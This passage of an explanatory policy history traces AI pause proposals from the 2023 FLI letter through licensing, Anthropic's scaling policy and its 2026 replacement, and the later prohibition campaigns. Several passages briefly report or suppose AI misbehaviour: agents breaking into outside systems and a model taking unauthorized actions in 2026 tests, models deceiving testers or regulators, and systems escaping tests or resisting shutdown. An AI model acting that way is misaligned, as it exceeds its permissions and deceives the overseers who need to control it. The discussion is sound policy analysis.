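Barnett also argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a global police state. As training gets cheaper, he reasoned, enforcement would have to reach more and more people, and any country that defected could become enormously rich. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the reward for defecting is far smaller. Stein-Perlman replied in the comments that states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarianism to preserve it. Alexander agreed that treaties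 usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep to them. This seems right, and it creates a tension in Barnett's case, because a pause that is harder to enforce is also less likely to last indefinitely.

The historical record is mixed. Barnett lists moratoria that ended quickly, including the recombinant DNA halt of 1974 and a 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. Heninger cites research on state referendums with close results, which found that about 40% of the policies they produced were still in force a century later. That share is surprisingly high for measures that barely passed, but most were no longer in force. Barnett's claim that waiting and fear reinforce each other doesn't depend on these precedents, and it is the part of his argument that anyone designing a pause most needs to answer.

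### How the September 2023 debate divided up the options

Barnett, Belrose and Manheim all wrote for the *AI Pause Debate (2023)* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander sorted the contributions by the kind of halt they favoured. No contributor defended the "simple pause", FLI's fixed-term demand, although many participants had signed FLI's letter. He called the letter "a watered-down compromise" that people had signed to show support for one or another of the positions it combined.

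The "surgical pause" would begin just before AI becomes dangerous. It is also limited in length, but the length depends on the West's lead in the race. If China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. This at least gives Aaronson a reason for the length, though the size of a lead is very hard to estimate.

In a "regulatory pause", training stops until governments have set up an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, and then resumes under its supervision. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious and compared it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the United States created in 1975. Since then, the country's nuclear power stations have had one meltdown, a partial one at Three Mile Island in 1979, but almost no reactors that began their approval under the commission have opened. He thought people who feared extinction might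 reasonably accept that trade-off, but those who expected AI to deceive the regulators would not. For them, he listed a "total stop".

A researcher at a major laboratory, writing under a pseudonym, wanted conditions to determine both when a pause began and when it ended. Training would continue until a model showed a dangerous ability in a standard test, for example by completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that the risk would not arise. The researcher preferred this to an immediate halt at GPT-4's level because safety researchers would get stronger models to study, more people would support a halt once they had visible evidence of danger, and nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. Laboratories were also beginning to make promises of this kind themselves. The researcher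 admitted that a condition is harder to explain, and guessed that a public campaign can get across only about five words.

These categories were less distinct in the debate itself than in Alexander's summary. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Manheim described a moratorium that would turn into lasting restrictions on any system not rigorously shown to be safe. Barnett answered that this was regulation, and that a moratorium normally means that nobody builds the technology until it ends. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, told Alexander that he had drawn the line between a mere pause and a regulatory one where opponents would draw it. She and PauseAI mostly wanted a long halt to give alignment research time to succeed or governments time to regulate effectively, and to keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

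### Conditions in place of dates

The argument for ending a pause when a condition is met, rather than on a set date, is that nobody knows much about how long the pause needs to be. FLI asked for six months, and Yudkowsky thought thirty years quite possible. Choosing the wrong date could do serious harm either way: training resumes before anyone can control the result, or the world goes without useful technology for years after the danger has passed. With a condition, the length depends on what researchers find out. Campaigners no longer have to answer "why six months?", but they do have to say in advance when it is safe to resume, which was Aaronson's other question.

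A halt that depends on evidence can also end in parts. Under Manheim's scheme, experts could clear one type of system while the rules for others stayed in place, so companies need not all start their largest possible training runs on the same day. This reduces the overhang problem but doesn't remove it, since such a halt may well last longer than one with a fixed end date. By 12 October 2023 a contributor to the same forum was calling for a global stop to frontier development "until x-safety consensus" (x-safety means safety from existential risks). This resembles the scientific half of the condition FLI adopted two years later.

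The first risk of dropping the end date is that the pause will depend instead on a condition nobody can meet. Aaronson wrote that, in the view of Yudkowsky and his followers, it would be safe to continue only when people understood AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they wouldn't do anything bad. Nobody could do that for GPT-4. Dean Ball later made a similar complaint about the phrase "until proven safe".

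A condition that is easier to meet can reveal too little about a model's safety. Suppose a model must complete 1,000 independent trials without trying to escape its test environment. A laboratory might run these in a week, but a perfect score would establish only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per trial, with 95% confidence. That is weak assurance for a system that millions of people use every day. The estimate also applies only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, which is in doubt.

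Someone also has to judge whether a condition has been met, whereas a six-month pause ends on a known date. Laboratories have billions of dollars at stake in lifting the pause. Regulators get blamed for an accident but get very little blame for a useful product that never appears, so they have reason to keep the pause in place. Belrose predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. Leaving the decision to scientists makes expertise more likely, but they would still have to settle whose views count and how many dissenters it takes to prevent a consensus.

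Setting a condition without a date also removes the pressure that Hunt wanted to put on governments. Legislators have a reason to finish their work if they know that training resumes in 18 months, but they may find delay convenient if training stays stopped until they finish. A halt could have both a condition for lifting it and fixed dates on which officials must publish their reasons for keeping it.

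The wording of a condition for lifting a pause can also obscure whether its supporters want it to be met. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Stephen Clare (2023) observed that people who oppose new housing don't usually say they are against building houses. They ask that the houses be affordable and attractive, and that construction not harm local wildlife. Each request sounds reasonable, but enough of them can stop a building as effectively as a ban. Conditions for lifting a pause can keep it in place in the same way.

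## After the deadline passed: from pausing to licensing, September 2023 to 2024

The six months ended on 22 September 2023 with no pause. The day before, in the press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), FLI asked governments for three rules instead of another pause. Anyone who accumulated large amounts of computing power would have to register it. Powerful AI systems would have to go through rigorous audits. Developers would need a licence to deploy such a system, and would get one only if they proved it was "safe, secure, and ethical".

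Of the three rules, licensing comes closest to a halt. The letter's pause would have stopped training, but licensing would let companies train any model and require permission only to release it. That would give little protection if a dangerous model escaped or was stolen before release. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, seems to have wanted more. He said in the press release that leaders needed the ability to "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous". None of the three rules would have given them that ability directly.

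FLI had also been asking for regulation since well before the deadline. The March letter called for auditing and certification, and in the press copy of the release, FLI linked its recommendations to *Policymaking in the Pause*, the brief it had published on 12 April. FLI therefore can't have turned to regulation because the pause failed, although in September it asked for regulation alone.

### The signatories look back

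FLI published statements from eight prominent signatories with the release. They judged the six months very differently, but none of them called for a new pause. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, saw plenty of talk and publicity but "not enough action". He wrote that legislators had passed no new laws, no major company had committed to openness about its training data, and nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up.

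Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and FLI, was delighted with the response to the letter. He had supported it to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people would respond, and he found the results "mindblowing". The public, and increasingly the experts, wanted regulation even more than he had realised. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved at how much work public officials were now putting in. Stuart Russell compared humanity before the letter to someone who gets an email from aliens announcing their arrival and sends an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he wrote, people returned to the office and read the email.

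Marcus judged the outcome by laws and company commitments and Tallinn by the number of worried people, so both could be right. FLI chose these statements for a press release, so they are weak evidence of what signatories thought in general. But they show that FLI's allies could regard the same missed deadline as either a failure or a success. Even Marcus, the most disappointed of the eight, did not conclude that FLI should have asked for something stronger.

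FLI's summary was closer to Marcus's. FLI wrote in its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, that "a pause never materialized" and that the arms race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified.

### A drug regulator for AI

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, still expected some kind of halt, but through regulation. In the interview in which he said he had never expected an immediate pause, he told Albergotti that AI needed an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug in the US until it has convinced the FDA's experts that the drug is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Tegmark wanted individual countries to set up such agencies for AI first, followed by an international one. Companies would have to wait for as long as they needed to show that their systems were safe.

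Under this arrangement, a pause lasts until the regulator is satisfied, so no one has to choose its length. Suppose that two companies each finish a model in January. One satisfies the regulator by March, after a pause of two months. The other can't explain why its model sometimes deceives testers, and in December it still has no licence, after a pause of eleven months so far. Tegmark also thought that companies would spend more on safety if they had to do so to get to market, as drug companies spend heavily on clinical trials.

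Albergotti objected that a regulator can only test a system that already exists, which might be too late. Tegmark cited biosafety laboratories as an example of governments regulating research, not just the sale of products. They allow some research on dangerous viruses only under close oversight. When Albergotti replied that a laboratory leak had happened anyway, Tegmark said this was a reason for stronger rules. His answer extends the regulatory model from releasing AI to developing it, which goes further than the licence in FLI's release. He also wanted AI chip makers to check who their big buyers were, and the law to make developers liable for serious harm. He conceded that liability couldn't help after an extinction, but said it might encourage caution through the smaller disasters that came first.

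The drug-regulator model also fits Tegmark's explanation of why companies had not stopped by themselves. He described them as driving at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog because there was a lot of money right at the edge. Many of them believed that whoever arrived first would gain enough power to stop the others. A company that slows down alone falls behind, whereas a legal standard slows its domestic competitors too. Foreign competitors are harder to deal with, but Tegmark called the problem of China overhyped, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a company that built superintelligence.

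Scott Alexander's "regulatory pause" would have stopped training until an agency like the FDA existed. Tegmark asked for the agency without the initial stop. That is much easier to ask of a legislature, but it lets companies keep training during the years it takes to pass a law and hire inspectors. Tegmark himself said that technology was moving much faster than policymaking, and he cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026.

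One practical reason to ask for licences was that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as Hurst reported. He and FLI now agreed on the form of regulation, but not on how strict it should be, which matters more. The FDA accepts statistical evidence from trials and weighs risks against benefits. FLI referred to proof in its release, and its newsletter that month featured a paper in which Steve Omohundro and Tegmark argued that only mathematical proofs of safety could guarantee controllable AGI. FLI didn't specify in the release which standard it meant. A licence that required mathematical proof would have amounted to a ban, because no developer could have given such a proof for any frontier model, while one on the FDA's terms might have delayed some products by a few months.

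Either version of licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as does a ban that is lifted only when certain conditions are met. The 2025 demand does the same for a whole class of technology, but scientists and the public would be the judges instead of an agency. Licensing is therefore a plausible halfway stage between FLI's 2023 and 2025 demands, although FLI's 2023 documents contain no sign that anyone planned it as one.

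### The statement that asked for nothing

The Center for AI Safety had already taken the opposite approach to FLI's. On 30 May 2023 it published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, a threshold or any other policy. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had been among FLI's prominent signatories.

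Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or how to prevent them. He said a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". He called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their fears only in private. CNN (2023) reported that the idea for the statement came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge.

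The tradeoff for this unity was that a chief executive could sign the statement and still approve a larger training run. Still, the signatures were useful to FLI. In its September release, Aguirre complained that companies acknowledged massive risks but were unable or unwilling to say when or how they might slow down. This complaint was much stronger because the companies' leaders had signed a warning about extinction.

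Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, declined to sign FLI's letter in 2023 but was glad that it existed. In October 2025, he took back his approval in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*: "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He wrote that the letter had weakened the later statement, which he considered better, and that opponents had for years used the letter to attack anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now.

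His complaint about how opponents used the letter is plausible, since the demand for a pause was easy to remember and mock. His claim that the letter weakened the extinction statement is harder to support. The statement came out two months later and was signed by the executives who had not signed the letter. Some of them may have found it easier to sign because the letter had made the subject respectable, as Tegmark hoped it would. Nobody can observe how the statement would have fared without the letter, and Mowshowitz offers no useful comparison. He did sign FLI's 2025 statement, which he placed between the two earlier texts because it asks for more than a priority and less than an immediate pause. It is about 30 words, roughly as long as Hendrycks's sentence.

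### Companies promise to pause later

Anthropic, a leading laboratory, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, three days before FLI's deadline (Anthropic, 2023). The company did not pause at once, but it promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the safety measures that their abilities required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

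The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals, for example, would be unlikely to steal the weights.

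Because a model might become dangerous between tests, Anthropic added a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. For example, if models became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that just avoided triggering them at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well short of 600. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, training had to stop until they were, unless further analysis showed that the test had been too cautious.

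Anthropic's policy was a conditional pause that supplied nearly every detail FLI's letter had left out, including what would trigger the pause and what would end it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. But the policy bound only Anthropic, which ran and interpreted the tests itself and could rewrite the policy with its board's approval. It also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

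In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards.

### What became of the promise

Anthropic's promise lasted about two and a half years. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The first big test still went well, and Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025. The company says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and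 biological weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Slower laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
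- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

The problem of competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". FLI's letter had tried to remove almost exactly this pressure by asking all key actors to stop together.

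Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers still thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they noticed that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean stopping. They preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they acknowledged that a real pause by a leading developer would have been a credible alarm, and that a published report finding the risk unacceptable won't have the same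 effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, still contains two narrow promises to delay. Both concern models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic clearly leads the field, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument or loses that lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own match theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

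Companies did later pause some work. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, OpenAI committed to a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and later resumed most of it. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

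On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he postponed the model's training, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to its release. Only a delay to training would resemble what FLI requested in 2023. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted the field to slow down and governments to legislate on its pace.

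These halts show that laboratories can stop some training without collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the November announcement. But the company chose the timing and length of its halt, and no preset threshold forced it to act. Critics in Congress cite the broken promises as a reason to legislate. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, Sanders's office quoted the pledges of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. That was somewhat unfair after the summer's pauses, but the companies had resumed most of the work by then.

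### "Imposed from the outside"

Aguirre had rejected promises of this kind long before Anthropic withdrew its own. In his post of 22 March 2024, a year after the letter, he wrote that even the companies that took safety seriously were experimenting until their systems became manifestly dangerous "and only then considering a pause". He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which had built in a margin to give early warning. It is fairer as a criticism of letting a company decide for itself when to pause.

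Aguirre welcomed what governments had done in the meantime. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. But technology had moved faster than regulation. Companies were speeding up, investing vast sums in larger systems, and lobbying hard against rules. Aguirre concluded that they put speed and competitive advantage first, so safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", by lawmakers.

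Aguirre thought that regulation would protect the industry's future as well as the public. He argued that aviation had flourished under a strict regulator, whereas the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had effectively stopped the growth of American nuclear power, in large part because training and safety standards were poor. Alexander had used nuclear power to show the harm an overcautious regulator can do. The two accounts are compatible, since an accident can make a regulator overcautious, but they lead to opposite advice about how strict regulation should be at the start.

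The post called the letter's proposed measures more urgent than ever but did not renew the call for a pause or ask for a ban. But Aguirre saw no reason to think that vastly more powerful and uncontrollable systems were necessary for the benefits people wanted from AI, and he preferred investment in systems that people could control. His view comes close to asking whether anyone should build the more powerful systems, and he had already taken a firmer position on that question in a November 2023 paper.

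This post is the best evidence from the period that the failed pause changed FLI's thinking. Aguirre explicitly argues from the companies' conduct that restraint must be compulsory. But his argument is about who should impose restraint, and it would support a licensing law, a compulsory six-month pause or a ban equally well. It also rests on a year of the companies' behaviour, not on the passing of the 22 September deadline in particular. The letter had already named governments as the fallback, so even the turn to lawmakers was partly a return to FLI's original plan.

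These documents therefore give only weak support to the claim that the lapse drove FLI to demand a prohibition. No FLI text from September 2023 or March 2024 says that a ban is necessary because the pause failed, and FLI's demands straight after the deadline were milder than a pause. Anthropic's retreat can't explain the demand for a prohibition, because it came four months after FLI had published it. The failure of the pause did give campaigners a good reason to stop relying on voluntary restraint, but they needed further reasons to decide that the law should forbid superintelligence rather than license it.

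## How prohibition became the leading demand, November 2023 to September 2025

Some of those further reasons appeared in print within a year of the pause letter. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, published that November, Aguirre (2023) argued that humanity should not build AI that beats human experts at nearly every intellectual task: "Not now, perhaps not ever." The title's "gates" are the boundary between systems like GPT-4 and much more capable ones. He cited human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as precedents. FLI's letter had used nearly the same list to support a six-month pause, which the examples fit less well.

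Aguirre revised the paper in 2024 and expanded it in March 2025 into *Keep the Future Human*. He wrote that the views were his own and not FLI's official position, though by 2025 he added that the two were compatible. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two of FLI's founders, commented on drafts. Meanwhile, MIRI and ControlAI were developing their own proposals for prohibitions.

### Why a licence would not be enough

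Aguirre thought that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI unless someone prevented it. Companies use each generation of AI to help build the next, and he saw nothing that would stop this process at human level. Once a system can do what human experts do, its owner can run many copies in parallel at high speed, or ask it to design its successor.

Aguirre gave several reasons why nobody could control the result. Researchers don't know how to make an AI care about what people want, rather than just know what they want and act as if it cared. Even if they did, an AI can't be both completely obedient and completely benevolent, because people sometimes ask for harmful things. Speed is another problem, and he asked readers to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than the executive does. A superintelligence would also think in ways that the person in charge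 couldn't follow, and he compared that person to a fern trying to control General Motors.

Aguirre says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", which is too strong. He relies partly on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly stated, the law is that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways of going wrong. But people may need to control only a few outcomes, such as whether a machine shuts down when they tell it to, and the law is less of an obstacle there. In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that the formal results are not thorough, and he hopes that a very different kind of AI could have provable safety properties.

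Aguirre's argument about international competition does more to explain why he wanted a ban. He argued that a superintelligence its builder couldn't control would threaten everyone, and one its builder could control would still threaten rival countries. If one country came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would therefore have a reason to attack first, and some of them have nuclear weapons. The 2023 letter had blamed the race for making developers careless, which a strict licensing agency might correct. On Aguirre's later argument, even a careful developer with a perfect safety record would be dangerous.

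He also argued that waiting does little harm compared with rushing. If humanity waits until it can build such systems safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake can't be undone. He admitted that cures for diseases would arrive later and called this a real loss. People who died in the meantime would never get those cures, so the argument depends on how likely catastrophe is. Aguirre thought loss of control extremely likely, but someone who put the chance at one in a million could accept his reasoning about waiting and still prefer to go ahead.

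The ban could later be lifted. In 2023 Aguirre wrote that humanity could choose "as a species" to build superhuman systems once it judged them safe enough. The 2024 revision asked for strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue" first, and the 2025 version asked for deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion. These are close to the conditions about science and the public that FLI adopted in October 2025, but FLI required public buy-in, which is a stronger condition because people can discuss something at length and still reject it.

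### The rising compute caps

Aguirre wanted to enforce the ban by capping the compute that goes into a model and the speed at which a system runs. In 2023 he gave no numbers for these caps except as an example in a footnote, but he set them in later versions.

| Version | Training cap (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Speed cap (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, illustration | 10²⁵ | half | 10¹⁶ |
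| 2024 revision | 10²⁶ | 5 times | 10¹⁶ |
| March 2025 | 10²⁷ | 50 times | 10²⁰ |

The training cap rose tenfold with each version. According to Aguirre, no one had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model by March 2025, so the cap would not have outlawed any existing product. The speed cap rose ten-thousandfold. Aguirre had estimated that GPT-4 needed at most about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does, so the earlier cap would have limited a model of that size to roughly human speed. The later cap would have let a single system use about 100,000 H100 chips.

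His plan starts with a step he labels "Pause". The US government asks every company that does business in America or uses American chips to stop training runs above the cap, and warns other countries that it may withdraw the request if they don't follow. Chip makers then build in security features that stop a large cluster from computing unless a remote overseer regularly gives permission. Finally, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree on binding limits and set up an agency to check compliance. The agency can lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if there are guarantees of safety.

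In a talk of March 2024, Aguirre (2024) still used "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for the same thing. A year later he separated them. To prevent superintelligence, *Keep the Future Human* would forbid training above the cap until an international agreement lifts it. Full AGI below the cap would instead need a licence. A developer would need approval of its safety plan before training and would have to guarantee a bounded risk of major harm before release. Everyone responsible for the system would be liable for harm without proof of fault, and grossly negligent executives could face criminal charges. Aguirre hoped that companies would therefore not build full AGI until they could make it controllable. He wrote in a heading that "we must not build AGI", but the law he drafted would forbid it mainly by setting terms that no company could yet meet.

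### Tool AI

Aguirre's alternative to AGI was "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can reliably control. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and expert-level intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. A general model that answers questions but can't act is also a tool, though a riskier one.

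Where a tool does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aircraft engineers already work this way. He hopes AI developers will write programs that a computer can prove have certain properties, for example that a human can always switch them off.

He expected these tools to deliver almost everything people want from AI. He argued that medicine doesn't need a million digital geniuses, because it has plenty of human researchers whom better tools could help. He quoted the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-level models could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth without any larger ones.

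Keeping tools from turning into something else is harder. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of his three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. Companies have since made such models autonomous. The leading models of 2026 work as agents for hours or days at a time and match experts in many fields, so an offer to ban AGI and keep today's AI is much harder to make now than in March 2025.

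### MIRI gives up on research alone

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had told supporters in December 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, now wrote that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

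MIRI's other reason for turning to politics was that the political response to AI had gone better than it feared. Bourgon wrote that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay was TIME's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. This suggests that the failure of the pause was not the only reason campaigners asked for more.

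It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge and justified confidence had "drastically changed" and developers could keep the systems out of reckless or malicious hands. Bourgon admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when that point had come. He mentioned a proposal from his colleague Nate Soares to avoid the problem by working on something other than AI, such as enhancing human intelligence, where success would be easier to recognise.

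Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the announcement that she thought research was still the institute's main strength, and that technical evidence would persuade government advisers better than philosophical arguments would. A commenter thought it possible to solve alignment within ten years. The commenter argued that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure proved little. One defender of the strategy conceded in reply that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected alignment research to succeed in time. Whether it will is a crux of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics.

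MIRI's language became blunter over the following months. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it wrote of agreements to put the brakes on frontier AI "for a very long time". In May its communications strategy gave the objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that the major powers should stop frontier development worldwide. MIRI said that many organisations agreed with it in private but asked for something milder in public, and it feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law until it no longer worked. It also had a smaller request, that governments and laboratories prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decided to. MIRI also insisted that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, so even the most radical of these groups wanted its ban to end eventually.

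The same strategy mentions plans for a short, powerful book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A few weeks earlier, a MIRI researcher had given a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), presenting the treaty meant to follow from the book's argument. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose first article bans the parties from developing superintelligence by any means.

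### ControlAI's twenty years

ControlAI staff published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, in October 2024. Only the first phase consists of prohibitions. Countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. In the second phase, international institutions would keep those rules from collapsing because of secret projects or rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and engineers would use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

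ControlAI's 20 years is forty times as long as the pause in FLI's letter, but it is an estimate of how long the measures could hold if governments carried them out properly, not a proposal that the ban lapse in 2044. An interviewer in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* mentions that the plan puts very advanced AI three to 15 years away, so measures that held for 20 years would last beyond that range. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said in the interview that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people and not "a successor species".

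ControlAI wrote that it had found no other attempt at a comprehensive plan for dealing with the extinction risk. Aguirre had published a staged plan for a worldwide cap eleven months earlier, although he said less about what should happen after that. He later endorsed *A Narrow Path* but warned that it needed even more political will than his own proposal. He described it as relying on outright bans and sending all frontier development through one international body, whereas he preferred restrictions that tighten as systems become more dangerous.

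ControlAI began lobbying without waiting for a treaty. *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks individual countries to adopt the rules at home first and then press others for an agreement. Any citizen can take part by contacting lawmakers.

### PauseAI keeps the pause and drops GPT-4

PauseAI never replaced "pause" with "ban" as its main demand. In October 2024 its proposed pause still covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The conditions for ending the pause, safety and democratic control, applied to all general AI above PauseAI's thresholds, a much broader category than superintelligence. PauseAI also proposed an international agency whose approval would be required for new training runs above a much smaller size, and suggested one billion parameters as the threshold.

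By February 2025, PauseAI's headline demand was for a "temporary" pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and no longer mentioned GPT-4. The limits hardly changed, with the thresholds staying at 10¹² parameters and 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. PauseAI replaced the criterion of abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so this limit was in effect still set at GPT-4's level.

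In the February version, PauseAI also gave up on getting a treaty through the summits. Three had taken place, and none had produced anything binding. PauseAI now wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. In *Mitigating pause failures*, it distanced itself from plans to move all advanced development into one organisation, which it thought would create a single point of failure. Even campaigns that agreed on stopping dangerous development therefore disagreed about what should remain afterwards.

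### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several who worked at leading laboratories. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to back the agreement with robust enforcement.

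The call left the choice of red lines to governments. Its organisers suggested prohibiting, for example, giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people can't shut down. A state could adopt all of these red lines and still allow its companies to pursue superintelligence, so the call is related to the demand for prohibition but doesn't make that demand itself. The call set the end of 2026 as the deadline for governments to have rules in place, whereas the six months in FLI's 2023 letter was the length of the pause it requested from laboratories.

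At the start of December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no such agreement appears to exist. The organisers had allowed about 15 months, but PauseAI had pointed out that treaties normally take years.

### Why the object changed

Most of the reasons campaigners gave at the time for naming superintelligence concerned control. Yudkowsky had written in TIME in March 2023 that the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people. Aguirre and MIRI developed this idea into demands for a ban. Aguirre gave another reason in his March 2024 talk, saying that superhuman general AI was the explicit goal of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

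AI companies later became more open about trying to build superintelligence. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That summer Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Campaigners could now call for a ban on superintelligence without first having to persuade people that anyone was trying to build it.

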